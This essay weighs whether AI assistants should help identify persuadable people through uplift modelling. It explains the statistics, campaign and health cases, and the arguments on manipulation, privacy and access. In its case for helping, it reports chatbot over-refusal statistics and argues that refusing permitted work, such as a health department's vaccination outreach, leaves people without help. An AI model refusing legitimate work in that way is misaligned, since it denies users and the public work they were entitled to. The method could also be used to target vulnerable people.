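# Should AI assistants refuse to help identify persuadable individuals?

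## What it means to identify persuadable people

Identifying persuadable people means predicting whose views or behaviour would change if someone contacted them. Marketers have built statistical models to do this since the late 1990s. American election campaigns adopted the idea in the following decade, and health researchers now apply it to patients. The work used to require a specialist, but AI assistants, the general-purpose chat programs that run on large language models, can now explain the method, write the code and run the analysis on a spreadsheet that a user uploads.

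People disagree about whether AI assistants should refuse to help identify persuadable individuals, help, or help only under certain conditions. The request is dual-use, meaning that the answer can serve both legitimate and harmful ends, because an analysis that finds people open to a good argument can also find people too weak to resist a bad one. The companies that develop assistants publish rules that bear on the choice. The debate is hard to follow without a precise definition of "persuadable", because the everyday and statistical meanings of the word refer to different people.

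### The treatment effect

In the statistical sense, a persuadable person is someone who would act (vote for the candidate, place the bet, book the vaccination) if contacted but not otherwise. The treatment effect is the person's outcome if contacted minus their outcome if not contacted. If acting counts as 1 and not acting as 0, a persuadable person has a treatment effect of 1. Someone who would do the same thing either way has an effect of 0, and someone who would act only if not contacted has an effect of −1.

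Nobody can observe this number for one individual, because only one of the two outcomes ever happens. If a campaign rings a voter and she then supports its candidate, there is no way to rerun the week without the call. Averages are another matter. Split a large crowd at random, contact one half, and the gap between the two halves' rates of action estimates the average effect. The same comparison works inside any subgroup that is large enough, such as women over 60 or customers who joined last year. For people with a given set of traits x, the quantity to estimate is

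τ(x) = P(Y = 1 | T = 1, X = x) − P(Y = 1 | T = 0, X = x)

where Y is 1 if the person acts and T is 1 if the person receives the contact. In words, it is the rate of action among contacted people with those traits minus the rate among similar people whom nobody contacted. Marketers call this difference "uplift".

When an analyst labels someone persuadable, the label describes people who resemble that person. Kou (2026) is unusually explicit about this in *Who Benefits from Telemonitoring?*, a study of a home blood-pressure programme in Singapore. In that study, "persuadable" means a patient with a positive estimated effect given their recorded traits, not an identified type of person.

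### From a trial to a contact list

An uplift model is a statistical model that estimates how the treatment effect differs between people. Building and using one takes four steps, and Barack Obama's 2012 re-election campaign went through all of them.

Identifying persuadable people starts with a randomised trial. In *Persuasion and Persistence*, Nickerson (2025) describes how the campaign matched about 750,000 registered voters with working landlines in 19 states into pairs on up to 13 traits, including age, party registration and voting history. The campaign then randomly chose one member of each pair to get a call from a volunteer. A few days after the call, an outside survey firm that did not know about the experiment rang both members of a random selection of the pairs and asked how they would vote. Nickerson notes that the primary purpose was to model who could be persuaded by such calls.

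The obvious way to model persuadability is to fit one model to the contacted people and another to the rest, then subtract the second prediction from the first. Radcliffe and Surry, in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees*, warn that this rarely works well on real data. In a typical mailing, perhaps 1 percent of people buy without the letter and 1.1 percent with it, so the strong pattern of who buys at all obscures the faint pattern of who buys because of the letter. Their own method is a decision tree that splits the population where the gap in purchase rates between contacted and uncontacted people differs most. Another option is to fit a single model with "contacted or not" as an input and run it twice for each person, once with contact and once without.

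The model then produces a susceptibility score for everyone on the list, including people who were never in the trial. Obama's analysts used a scale from 0 to 10, according to MIT Technology Review's *How Obama Wrangled Data to Win His Second Term* (2012). To check the scores, analysts rank people whose data the model has not seen, cut the ranking into bands, and compare contacted with uncontacted people inside each band. In Kou's study the programme improved blood-pressure control by 19 percentage points in the top tenth of patients, by 12 points in the next 40 percent and by almost nothing in the 40 percent after that. (Kou had no randomised trial and compared participants with similar non-participants, so part of the 19 points may come from differences between them.)

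Last, someone makes a contact list by sorting the names by score and choosing a cutoff. The cutoff may be where the budget runs out, or where the expected gain from a call no longer covers its cost.

A model can rank people well enough to target a campaign and still provide little evidence about any one of them. Singh (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests*, tested several models on nearly 14 million advertising records. With the best model, the top 20 percent of customers by score accounted for 77.7 percent of the extra visits that the advertising produced. But when Singh used another model to put a margin of error around each customer's estimate, the effect was clearly positive for only 1.9 percent of customers and clearly negative for 0.1 percent. For the other 98 percent, it could have been positive or negative. Singh ran the second model on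 a much smaller sample, and more data might narrow some of the margins.

### Four groups, four thousand people

Marketers sort people into four groups by what they would do with and without being contacted. An example with 1,000 people in each group shows why this sorting matters.

| Group | Marketers' name | Act without contact | Act with contact | Extra actions from 1,000 contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
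| Certain to act anyway | Sure things | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| Persuadable | Persuadables | 30% | 38% | +80 |
| Certain not to act | Lost causes | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Put off by contact | Sleeping dogs | 50% | 46% | −40 |

Contacting all 4,000 people gains 40 extra actions, or one for every 100 calls, because losses in the fourth group cancel half the gain from the second. Contacting only the second group gains 80 extra actions from 1,000 calls, or one for every 12 or 13.

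Now suppose the organisation has the more common kind of model, which ranks people by how likely they are to act. It puts the first group at the top. The campaign rings 1,000 people and 900 of them act, so the response rate looks good, but the calls have changed nothing. Radcliffe and Surry report a similar case at US Bank. When the bank mailed the 30 percent of customers whom a likelihood model ranked highest, it made almost no extra sales. An uplift model found a different 30 percent, who supplied 90 percent of the extra sales that a mailing to everyone would have brought. Both men worked for firms that sold uplift modelling, so they had a reason to choose a favourable case, but the arithmetic above shows that such a result is not strange.

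Reversing the likelihood ranking does not help either. In the example, the people least likely to act are the third group, and calling them gains nothing. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, found much the same in a randomised trial of reminders to renew financial-aid applications, which covered more than 53,000 New York college students. Reminding the students least likely to file, the natural choice for reaching those in most need, would have done very poorly. The best students to start with were those in the middle. In the worked example, however, the middle is the worst group to call, because calling the people at 50 percent puts them off and loses 40 actions. A rule that targets the likely, the unlikely or the middle therefore does not carry over safely from one setting to another.

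The fourth group seems to turn up most in efforts to keep customers from leaving. In Radcliffe and Surry's account, one mobile-phone operator's retention campaign raised departures from 9 to 10 percent. Elsewhere the group is harder to detect. In Kou's study, the bottom tenth of patients did 7 points worse with the programme, but the margin of error includes zero. Athey and colleagues saw no sign that reminders put any students off.

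Most people in the "persuadable" second group are not persuadable. Of its 1,000 people, 300 act without a call and 380 act with one, so at least 620 are not persuadable, and the trial cannot show exactly how many of the rest are. Perhaps the call moved 80 people and put off nobody, or perhaps it moved 380 who would otherwise have stayed at home and put off all 300 who would otherwise have acted. Either case would produce the same 30 and 38 percent. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that a trial of any size leaves this kind of uncertainty, except in degenerate cases. The share of people put off can be anything up to the rate of action without contact (here 0.30) or the rate of inaction with it (here 0.62), whichever is smaller. Adding the 8-point average effect gives a range of 80 to 380 persuadable people, though the upper end is hard to believe for a phone call. More detail about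 each person can narrow the range but seldom reduces it to a single number. *Better Targeting with Uplift Modelling* (2018), a leaflet from Radcliffe's consultancy, Stochastic Solutions, acknowledges that nobody can perform the four-way sorting "for real" and offers it as a tool for thinking.

### Stand-ins for persuadability

Most organisations have never run a suitable trial, and trials big enough for modelling are expensive. Radcliffe and Surry's rule of thumb is that the average effect multiplied by the number of people in each arm should be at least 500. In the worked example the average effect is one percentage point (40 extra actions from 4,000 people), so each arm would need 50,000 people. Even the Obama trial falls short. It had about 15,000 usable survey answers across both arms and a gap of 2.1 points between them, which gives a figure of roughly 160.

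People therefore use stand-ins, traits that sound like persuadability and are easier to look up. In politics the usual ones are "undecided" and "moderate". MIT Technology Review reports that when the women's group Emily's List tested its mail in 2006, the letters had little effect on voters with mid-range partisanship scores and far more on soft Republicans. A score in the middle may mean that a voter is torn between the parties, or that the database holds almost nothing about them. "The scores in the middle are the people we know less about," said Chris Wyant, who ran Obama's 2012 campaign in Ohio. The field experiments test whether campaigns can do better than this in practice.

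Other stand-ins for persuadability are more troubling because they can be used to exploit people. Burkell and Regan (2019), in *Voter preferences, voter manipulation, voter analytics*, describe profiling that infers personality traits such as neuroticism from people's online behaviour, so that a campaign can appeal to what they call "non-rational vulnerabilities". Anxiety, loneliness and debt are similar stand-ins. These characteristics suggest a way to influence someone, but they don't measure the treatment effect, which is how much a message would actually change what that person does. An anxious voter may be immovable, and a customer in debt may delete every offer unread. Influencing a person through a weakness such as debt, grief, addiction or cognitive decline, instead of through reasons, exploits a vulnerability.

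An uplift model ranks people by treatment effect, which measures how far a contact moves them but not how it does so. If debt happens to predict who responds to an offer, the model will rank indebted people high without anyone having asked for them, and the analyst may not notice. The advertising records that Singh used had anonymous column names, and the strongest predictor of who would respond was a column called "f8". The model still found the movable fifth of the customers, but nobody reading the results could tell what made them movable.

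### Choosing whom, and choosing what to say

Selection means choosing whom to contact, and tailoring means choosing what to say to a given person or group. "Microtargeting" means doing either or both with detailed data about individuals or small groups, and people who debate it publicly often don't distinguish between the two. A health department that phones 1,000 selected families and reads them all the same script is selecting but not tailoring. If a shop shows every visitor a different advertisement, it is only tailoring.

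The two do interact, because a treatment effect is always the effect of a particular contact. Identifying persuadable people therefore requires specifying what would persuade them. The 8-point gain in the worked example is the gain from that call, with that script, in that month. In one of the Obama campaign's mail tests, older women warmed to its health policies after reminders about preventive care, and younger women did so after hearing about contraceptive coverage.

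### Three requests

The same analysis can arrive from very different hands.

Suppose a local campaign uploads its voter file and asks an assistant which voters are persuadable. In the United States, such a file starts from public records. Rubinstein's *Voter Privacy in the Age of Big Data* lists name, address, usually date of birth, in many states party affiliation, and a record of when the person voted (though not for whom). Political data firms then add consumer data. Campaigns typically use the file to compute two scores, one for how likely each person is to support the candidate and one for how likely they are to vote. Neither score measures whether contacting a voter would change anything, and the file has no record of what past contact changed. An assistant that identifies persuadable voters from the file alone is therefore guessing from proxies, however precise the scores look.

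An online betting firm that asks which customers respond to bonus offers could mean those who claim a bonus or those who bet more because of it. The firm's logs record who claimed a bonus, but that can include customers who had already decided to bet. Radcliffe and Surry call this almost the worst outcome for a seller, who pays for the offer and loses margin on a sale that would have happened anyway. The firm would do better to identify the customers who bet more because of the bonus, but a list of them is also more dangerous, since it may include people who have lost control of their gambling.

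A health department asks which unvaccinated families might accept a measles vaccine after a call. Some will book an appointment without prompting, some will refuse regardless, and a few may become more opposed because an official called. The department has a limited number of nurses to make calls, so it wants them to focus on families who might accept only if called. Its problem is formally identical to the betting firm's, but here a family that changes its mind stands to gain.

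### How much an assistant might supply

An assistant can help with any of these requests to very different degrees. In rough order of involvement, it might supply:

1. A general explanation: what a treatment effect is, and why a likelihood score misleads.
2. A trial design: how many people to include, how to randomise them and what to measure afterwards.
3. Code for an uplift model, which users run on their own data, so that the assistant never sees a name.
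4. Group analysis, or segmentation: the assistant reads the data and reports which kinds of people moved most, such as renters under 40 or recently diagnosed patients.
5. Scores for named people: the same list back again, with a number beside each name.
6. Action on the scores: the assistant draws the line, writes the messages and sends them or places the calls, perhaps with nobody checking in between.

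An assistant gives partial help when it stops partway and says what it is leaving out. Where it should stop is less obvious than the list suggests, because a user can often take the next step alone. With working code and a voter file, a user can score named people within minutes. Group analysis can also let a user score individuals. Kou made a simple rule by hand from the traits that mattered most in the models, chiefly blood-pressure history. Among patients whose blood pressure was uncontrolled at the start, the rule ranked people better than any of the five models. Anyone with such a rule and a list of patients can score them by hand, without a model.

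## The case for refusing

The case for refusing draws mainly on philosophers who study manipulation and on legal and political scholars who study voter privacy. They were writing about campaigns and advertising platforms, and they wanted new laws or public disclosure. Applying their reasoning to an AI assistant requires one more premise, that anyone who knowingly supplies the means for a wrong shares responsibility for it. Most people already accept this about human consultants. They would hold an analyst partly responsible for knowingly giving a fraudster a list of lonely pensioners, even if someone else made the calls.

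### Bypassing a person's judgement

The moral core of the case is an argument about respect:

1. Influencing people respectfully means appealing to their judgement, with reasons or offers that they can weigh.
2. A susceptibility score ranks people by how far a message moves them, whether or not it works through their judgement.
3. Choosing contacts by that score therefore treats people as targets and their judgement as beside the point.
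4. So an assistant should not produce such scores.

*Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) describes bypassing someone's judgement as manipulation, which it defines as intentionally and covertly influencing people's decisions by exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. An influence is covert if people are unaware of it and could not easily discover it by asking themselves what was affecting their choice. *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019), a longer version of the argument, gives the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. She persuades them if she argues that shoppers stay out longer in summer or offers overtime pay, and coerces them if she threatens to sack them. In both cases the staff know what she is doing. But if she is bluffing and has no power to sack anyone, she manipulates them,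 because they no longer understand their own options. This harms their autonomy, meaning their capacity to decide for reasons they recognise as their own.

This account sometimes covers selection alone, even when the message itself is harmless. A doctor's contact details on a health website are unlikely to influence anyone covertly. But if the doctor is a psychiatrist, and the advertisement appears only to people the advertiser suspects are depressed, at the times of day when they probably feel worst, Susser and colleagues would condemn it as manipulative. The wording could be the same in both cases, with only the audience and timing changed.

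Selection is not always enough, though. Susser and colleagues treat hiddenness as the only strictly necessary condition of manipulation, and close targeting as something that makes it worse. They call an influence hidden when it defeats the reliable assumptions people get by on. Hardly anyone who gets a campaign call knows about the score behind it, but that alone does not make the influence hidden in this sense. They explain this in answer to the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who had asked whether a government that puts graphic warnings on cigarettes must also explain the psychology that makes them work. They reply that smokers can roughly tell why the warnings are there. The influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had paid officials to introduce the warnings so that smokers would turn to drink.

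A voter who gets a call in October probably assumes that the campaign hopes to win her over, and she is right. A gambler who gets a bonus offer may assume that it rewards good customers. If he got it because a model identified him as someone who cannot stop, he is wrong about something that matters to his decision. By that test, there is a stronger case against the betting firm's list than against the campaign's.

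Susser and colleagues also require manipulation to be intentional, yet an uplift model can single out indebted people without anyone meaning it to. They partly address this by judging practices instead of single cases. They count a practice as manipulative if a reasonable person should expect it to result in manipulation. A betting firm that never checks what drives its scores arguably fails that standard. The standard also suits an assistant, which will seldom learn what happened to the people on a list.

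The weak step in the argument about respect is the move to treating people as targets, because being persuadable is different from being manipulated. On Susser and colleagues' account, people can be manipulated even if they would have made the same choice anyway, so someone with a treatment effect of 0 can still be a victim. A persuadable voter who changes her mind after hearing a good argument has suffered no wrong. A defender of refusal might answer that the problem is the caller's indifference, since he has a list of people who will change their minds and does not care why. That answer fits the rival account in *(Online) manipulation* (Klenk, 2021), which describes manipulation as "sometimes hidden, always careless". If manipulation need not be hidden, telling people about the selection would not be enough to excuse it.

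*Autonomy and online manipulation*, a reply to Susser and colleagues, argues that a victim of manipulation can remain fully autonomous, so anyone who says manipulative technology makes people less autonomous needs evidence that it does. If that is right, the case for refusing has to rest on the disrespect involved in manipulation or on some other harm.

### Scores that nobody agreed to

The privacy argument is that a susceptibility score wrongs people even if no one ever sends them a message, because they can't find out about the score or object to it. People should be able to do both with records that others use to make decisions about them.

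Rubinstein judges American campaigns by the "fair information practices", a set of principles from a 1973 federal report. The principles rule out secret systems of personal records and call for ways for people to see their records, correct them, and prevent their use for a new purpose without consent. Campaigns score every registered voter and offer no general way to see the file or opt out. They also prefer secrecy. One official in Mitt Romney's 2012 campaign advised against making the analysis obvious because "voters get creeped out".

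Campaigns reply that much of the file is already public record. Rubinstein answers that gathering scattered records in one place changes what others can learn from them, a distinction the US Supreme Court drew in 1989. Another answer is that persuadability is not in the public record, so an analyst or assistant who computes the score creates new personal information.

How much voters mind is less clear. Rubinstein cites a 2012 telephone survey in which 86 percent of American adults did not want campaigns to tailor advertisements to their interests. But people who object to tailored advertisements might not care how a campaign decides whom to call. Rubinstein concedes that the seriousness of the privacy harms is still unsettled.

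In *Privacy, Voter Surveillance and Democratic Engagement*, a paper commissioned by Britain's data-protection regulator, Bennett and Oduro-Marfo (2019) explain why privacy might matter especially in politics. The reason depends on one's theory of democracy. Liberals want people to have a private space to form their own views. Those who stress participation worry that people will not sign petitions or join protests if they expect to be monitored. Those who stress deliberation think citizens need conditions in which they can reflect and take one another's interests seriously.

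Bennett and Oduro-Marfo ask how much a political speaker should be allowed to know about the audience. The United States allows a great deal, and Japan virtually nothing. In most democracies whose data-protection laws cover parties, Bennett and Oduro-Marfo see little evidence that the restrictions have stopped parties from doing their job. Defenders of refusal can therefore argue that democracy does not depend on detailed files about voters. But most of those laws regulate political profiling without banning it, so they are weak evidence for a complete refusal.

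Selective contact can also remove a campaign's claims from public argument. Burkell and Regan contrast Donald Trump's online advertising in 2016 with two television advertisements that provoked wide public debate, Lyndon Johnson's "Daisy" and George H. W. Bush's "Willie Horton". Trump's campaign ran 50,000 to 60,000 versions of its advertisements a day, so there was no single version for the public to argue about. Most of this effect comes from tailoring the messages, but selecting who receives them adds to it, because the people left out cannot answer claims they never see.

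### One assistant, millions of users

Some practices are tolerable only while they are rare, and scoring people by how persuadable they are may be one of them. It used to be rare because it took skill and money, and an assistant that helps everyone who asks greatly reduces the need for both. A developer's decision about whether its assistant will help is more like a law than like a consultant's decision to take on one more campaign, because it applies to millions of users at once.

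In 1978 the philosopher Joel Rudinow observed that one kind of manipulation, tempting people with well-chosen incentives, is uncommon because few people know enough about others' weaknesses. Susser and colleagues quote him and argue that technology has since removed this limit. They worry most that manipulation will become banal. In the longer article, they argue that once manipulation is standard practice, it becomes harder to identify particular cases and to think of people as responsible for their own choices.

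Scale multiplies whatever is wrong with the practice, but it does not show that anything is wrong. If scoring is harmless, making a million lists is no cause for alarm. The argument from scale also depends on how much an assistant adds to the tools people already have.

### Who gains from the scores

Good persuadability scores require large data files and large trials, so the organisations that already hold the most data gain the most from them. An assistant that offers everyone the same help may therefore widen the gap between these organisations and their rivals. Rubinstein reports a concern that poor access to voter databases will keep out political newcomers. Susser and colleagues point out that, among the people targeted, communities under closer surveillance have more of their weaknesses on record.

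People the model ranks low can be harmed too. Rubinstein describes "political redlining", Philip Howard's term for ignoring voters who respond badly to a campaign's messages, live in uncompetitive districts or seldom vote. One political advertising firm told prospective clients that "only a small percentage of the public matters. The rest is waste." Selection alone causes this harm, even when the campaign's messages are honest.

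A campaign could also try to lower turnout. With different data, a model that estimates who would vote because of a message can estimate who would stay at home because of one. Bennett and Oduro-Marfo cite attempts by Trump's 2016 campaign to suppress votes with negative advertisements targeted by race, ethnicity and economic status.

Unequal benefit is a better reason to regulate data than to make an assistant refuse. The largest data holders employ their own analysts, so a refusal would hardly slow them down, and it would most hinder newcomers who have no analysts.

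### A rule that is hard to argue with

The last argument concerns how an assistant should decide, given what it can know:

1. An assistant usually cannot check who is asking or what they will do with the answer.
2. If its decision turns on the purpose, a user with a bad purpose can state a good one.
3. A rule that turns on what the user asks for gives a liar less to work with.
4. So a flat refusal protects people better than case-by-case judgement.

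The premises are plausible here because the harmful and harmless analyses look alike. A betting firm could rename "bonus" as "reminder" and "bets" as "appointments", and the code would run the same. Specialists also find the boundaries unclear. Burkell and Regan want to regulate personality profiling in particular, but they admit it is hard to separate from other kinds of profiling because it is the latest stage in a continuum. An assistant would have to make that distinction during a conversation with someone who wants it to help.

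But users can disguise the request as well as the purpose. Someone who learns that "persuadable" triggers a refusal can ask for "variation in treatment effects" instead. A rule broad enough to catch that wording would also block Kou's blood-pressure study, which used the same methods. If the assistant refused only to score named people, the rule would be easier to apply, but a user who has the code can do the scoring without the assistant. A simple rule would therefore be either very broad or easy to evade.

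### Two objections

Every speaker chooses an audience, and nobody thinks a canvasser wrongs a household by skipping it because it has the rival's poster in the window. Rubinstein accepts up to a point that microtargeting is similar, likening it to the work of a ward captain, a party's neighbourhood organiser who uses local knowledge to appeal to residents. But microtargeting is more precise, efficient and individual. Residents could also meet the captain and had a fair idea of what he knew about them, whereas they have little idea what a database holds.

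These are differences of degree, and they support openness more than prohibition. Rubinstein himself proposes that campaigns disclose their data practices and label targeted advertisements, and that commercial data brokers face new limits. He calls this proposal modest by necessity, because the US Constitution protects political speech so strongly. That protection restricts governments, so a company can still set stricter rules for its own product. Even so, the objection refutes the claim that selecting an audience is wrong in itself, though it does not refute the complaint about secret scoring.

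The other objection is that refusing only in politics looks arbitrary, because a voter who responds to a phone call loses very little compared with a gambler, who can lose his house. Defenders reply that influencing a voter also affects other people. Burkell and Regan argue that the effects on shoppers may be fairly small, such as an impulse purchase, whereas swaying a small share of voters can decide a close election for everyone. Susser and colleagues add that elections are meant to record citizens' own decisions, so hidden influence undermines the institution as well as the individual.

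These are good reasons for extra care in politics, but they do not justify less care elsewhere. Gambling addiction, for example, is much more serious than an impulse purchase. The contrast between voters and customers may also be fading. Bennett and Oduro-Marfo observe that many parties now behave much like marketing organisations.

### Which requests the arguments reach

The arguments apply differently to the campaign using its voter file, the betting firm offering bonuses and the health department trying to reach unvaccinated families.

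| Reason to refuse | Campaign | Betting firm | Health department |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses judgement | If scores track a weakness | Yes | If the call hides its purpose |
| No consent to scoring | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Scale | If the practice is wrong | If the practice is wrong | If the practice is wrong |
| Benefits go to data holders | Yes | Yes | Barely |
| Simple rules resist deception | Yes | Yes | Yes |
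| Elections bind everyone | Yes | No | No |

Only the arguments from consent and simple rules each support refusing all three requests. Consent applies to the betting firm and the health department because their customers and patients gave their details for another purpose, although some may have agreed to wider use. Both arguments cover the health department only because neither depends on whether the people on the list would benefit. If an assistant refuses the health department, the nurses' calls do less good.

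The argument about judgement is much weaker against the health department, because a nurse who says "our records show no measles vaccination for your daughter" and answers the parents' questions is not manipulating anyone. Even well-meant manipulation would do harm, according to Susser and colleagues, because it damages the way a person decides whatever the outcome, though they allow that the benefit can occasionally outweigh the harm.

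The argument for refusing based on the stakes of elections applies only to the campaign. The account of manipulation as hidden exploitation applies most clearly to the betting firm, which an assistant would still help if it refused only political requests.

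## The case for helping

The case for helping starts from the view that finding persuadable people is ordinary lawful analysis, which an assistant should do as readily as it forecasts a shop's sales. Its sources include political scientists who have worked with campaign data, consultants to small campaigns, and free-expression groups that test how often chatbots refuse political requests. Few of them were writing about assistants producing susceptibility scores, so some of their evidence applies only loosely. Supporters need not think every use of a score is good. They argue that refusing also does harm, and that anyone who wants an assistant to refuse should have to show that helping would do more harm.

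### Persuasion needs an audience

Elections rest on the assumption that voters can change their minds. A candidate who hopes to persuade voters honestly must still reach those who might listen, and can usually afford to reach only some of them. A campaign that cannot find these voters tends to talk to its own supporters, whom it already knows.

In *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (2014), Nickerson and Rogers describe something close to this in Ohio. Nickerson ran experiments for Obama's 2012 campaign, and Rogers co-founded an institute that advises progressive groups. They use records from Catalist, a data firm with progressive clients, covering tens of millions of contacts with voters over three presidential elections. In 2004, when few clients used predictive scores, most contacts went to likely Democrats, including many who were certain to vote and needed no persuading. By 2008 more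 clients used scores, and contacts clustered among likely Democrats who seldom voted and among regular voters with middling partisanship scores. The argument predicts this shift towards the middle, but the shift is weak evidence for it because Catalist's clients changed between elections and a middling score is only a stand-in for persuadability.

Scores also help campaigns find supporters in neighbourhoods where the other party is strong. Campaigns used to skip these areas because identifying the few friendly voters there cost too much, so scores partly answer the complaint about political redlining. But Nickerson and Rogers also warn that when many organisations use similar scores, some people hear from all of them and others from almost none. In 2012, people with low turnout scores were the neglected group.

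Choosing whom to contact can serve voters' own judgement. Before Oregon's 2008 Senate election, Rogers and Nickerson worked with a group that supported abortion rights. The group used a survey to find voters who shared its view, then wrote to tell them that the sitting senator did not. Kalla and Broockman (2017) report that the letter changed votes. The recipients learned a fact that mattered to them and drew their own conclusions. Sending the same letter to every household might have won the senator some votes from opponents of abortion. However, the group found its audience by asking people what they thought, which is more open than scoring them. Kalla and Broockman add that few campaigns could repeat this approach, because it needs an incumbent who disagrees with many of his own supporters and a rival who can identify them.

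The democratic argument therefore defends selection when the message gives people reasons. It does not defend a list sorted by anxiety.

### Small campaigns and large ones

According to the equal-access argument, a refusal mostly burdens smaller campaigns, because their large rivals already have persuadability scores. Nickerson and Rogers illustrate the value of these scores with a hypothetical campaign in a state of 8.5 million voters, about the size of Florida's electorate. Contact raises support by 2 percentage points on average, but the effect is 6 points among the most responsive fifth of voters, 4 among the next fifth, 2 among the middle fifth and zero among the fourth. Among the last fifth, contact lowers support by 2 points. The table compares contacting people at random with contacting the most responsive first.

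| Share of voters the campaign can contact | Votes gained without scores | Votes gained with scores | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 34,000 | 102,000 | 200% |
| 40% | 68,000 | 170,000 | 150% |
| 60% | 102,000 | 204,000 | 100% |
| 80% | 136,000 | 204,000 | 50% |

Nickerson and Rogers conclude that small campaigns benefit most from scores but can least afford the analysts and databases they require. Their numbers are generous, but small campaigns would still benefit most wherever some people respond more than others, because the first people on a good list are the most valuable to contact.

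Votes decide elections, though, not percentage improvements. Suppose a richer campaign can contact 60 percent of voters and a poorer one 20 percent. If neither has persuadability scores, the richer campaign gains 68,000 more votes. If both have them, its advantage grows to 102,000, and if only the richer campaign has them, to 170,000. Giving everyone scores helps the poorer campaign only because the richer one already has them. In a country where no campaign used scores, the same arithmetic would be a reason to keep it that way.

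Large campaigns in the United States have analysts, and an AI assistant could do the same work for small campaigns that cannot hire one. *How AI Could Reshape Down-Ballot Campaigns*, an article in the trade magazine Campaigns & Elections, cites a survey of nearly 1,000 local Democratic candidates, 49 percent of whom said they had received only some, very little or none of the help they needed. Eric Wilson, who runs the Republican-aligned Center for Campaign Innovation, tells the magazine that AI will make consulting "more accessible to down ballot campaigns", meaning those for lower offices. Consultants hope to cut their prices by automating tasks such as voter targeting and modelling. Yet OpenAI's *Political Campaigning Restrictions* forbids anyone to use ChatGPT or the company's other products to assess which voter should get which campaign message, work that a well-funded campaign can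 keep paying a data firm to do.

An assistant cannot supply a randomised trial, however. A school-board district may have fewer voters than one arm of a suitable trial requires, so a small campaign will often have to guess from proxies unless its party shares better data. Refusals are also only one barrier to access. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Democratic operatives have adopted AI much more slowly than Republicans, and that the Democratic National Committee bars staff from using ChatGPT and Claude, though it allows Google's Gemini. Voters may not welcome equal access either. Schneier writes in *AI and the Future of American Politics* that, if these tools catch on, the people texting voters may include state representatives and school-board members as well as candidates in the tightest national races.

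### The calls that nobody makes

Over-refusal, which means refusing a request that the rules allow, can be a moral failure as well as an inconvenience, as the health department's request shows. Public-health workers have long divided populations into segments to spend small budgets well, a practice they call social marketing. Suppose the department has 4,000 families to reach, split into the same four groups of 1,000 as in the earlier worked example, and its nurses can make 1,000 calls. Calling families at random would produce 10 extra vaccinations, while calling the persuadable group would produce 80. If the assistant refuses and the department has no other way to choose whom to call, 70 more children go without the vaccine.

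Nobody will trace those 70 children to a refusal, but a newspaper can easily trace a harmful list to the assistant that made it. A company that wants to avoid blame will therefore refuse too often. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, similarly notes that companies may restrict speech more than necessary to protect their reputations or avoid regulators.

A defender of refusing can reply that causing harm is worse than failing to prevent it. Most people agree, and that gives extra weight to the harm done by helping, but the harm that refusing fails to prevent still counts. A better reply is that the harm from refusing depends on how scarce the contacts are. A department that could text all 4,000 families for almost nothing would lose little by doing without scores, as long as few families reacted badly to the message. Nurses' time is scarce, so the case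 for helping is much stronger when nurses make the calls.

### Who decides which persuasion is acceptable

Supporters of helping accept that a developer's policy works like a law, and object that nobody elected the developer. The policy may also apply in more than one country. Calvet-Bademunt (2026) points out in *How Governments Worldwide Are Shaping What AI Can Say About Politics* that many technology companies apply the same rules everywhere.

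Tests suggest that chatbot developers set very different limits on political speech. In 2025 the think tank The Future of Free Speech gave each of eight models 64 lawful but contentious requests. Grok 4 answered all of them, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 73 percent, and Alibaba's Qwen3 answered 53 percent. Claude always supplied arguments for a position when asked, but it wrote only 58 percent of the requested Facebook posts. The think tank warns of "algorithmic gatekeeping". Newer models have since replaced all eight, and refusals were already falling. In a smaller test in 2024, Anthropic's models answered only 36 percent of requests.

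The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) adds evidence that users cannot easily tell why an assistant refuses. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked ten models for flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. The models refused 14 percent of requests about countries that permit such criticism and 34 percent about countries that restrict it, even though the researchers were asking from Australia. Some models cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, then wrote the same kind of flyer about Donald Trump or King Charles. The Board could not determine the cause. A local campaign whose assistant refuses to analyse its voter file would have just as much trouble telling whether the refusal came from a company rule or an unintended effect of training.

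In the United States this objection is moral rather than legal, because developers have a strong legal right to refuse. The Future of Free Speech's *Comments to the Federal Trade Commission* (2026) argues that the Constitution protects developers' editorial discretion in setting policies for their models, and that the government may not compel balance. To judge how well companies use that discretion, the think tank borrows a test from international human rights law, which does not bind them: a restriction should be clear, serve a legitimate aim and be the least intrusive way to achieve it. A flat refusal to identify persuadable people could be clear, and protecting voters from manipulation is a legitimate aim. But refusal is probably not the least intrusive way, because a rule against exploiting vulnerabilities would pursue the same aim and block less. OpenAI says its campaign limits are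 meant to give society "more time to adapt to AI", which is a better reason for a temporary rule than for a permanent one.

The evidence about speech applies only partly to scoring, because the chatbot tests measured refusals to write things, while a susceptibility score is a private estimate about another person, who also has interests. If an assistant won't score voters, the campaign can still say anything to anyone. *Another year, another session of AI overregulation* (2026), from the American free-speech group FIRE, offers a different defence. It argues that liability belongs to the person who commits fraud, because "Fraud is still fraud, whether you use a pen or a keyboard". FIRE is arguing against new statutes, and its comparison fits an assistant that explains a method or drafts a letter better than one that ranks named people, since a pen does not help a fraudster choose victims.

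Developers also have to make judgments if they help with whatever is lawful. The Oversight Board objects that models may be spreading the effects of national laws that violate human rights. Developers who follow every country's law let repressive governments set the limits, but following human rights standards instead requires interpreting them. The objection to developers as arbiters is therefore a reason for them to keep their restrictions few and explain them publicly, but they will still have to use discretion.

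### Small effects and close elections

Nickerson and Rogers show that targeting can gain enough votes to decide a close election, which weakens the argument, sometimes made by supporters of helping, that it moves too few votes to worry about. In their Florida example, a campaign that reaches half the people it tries to contact gains 85,000 votes without scores. With scores, it can leave out the two least promising fifths of the electorate and gain 102,000. The difference of 17,000 votes is only 0.2 percent of the total, but it equals 23 percent of Obama's winning margin in Florida in 2012. They also estimate that using scores to get supporters to the polls, instead of targeting by neighbourhood, would have brought that campaign 8,525 more votes, enough to have decided the 2000 presidential election.

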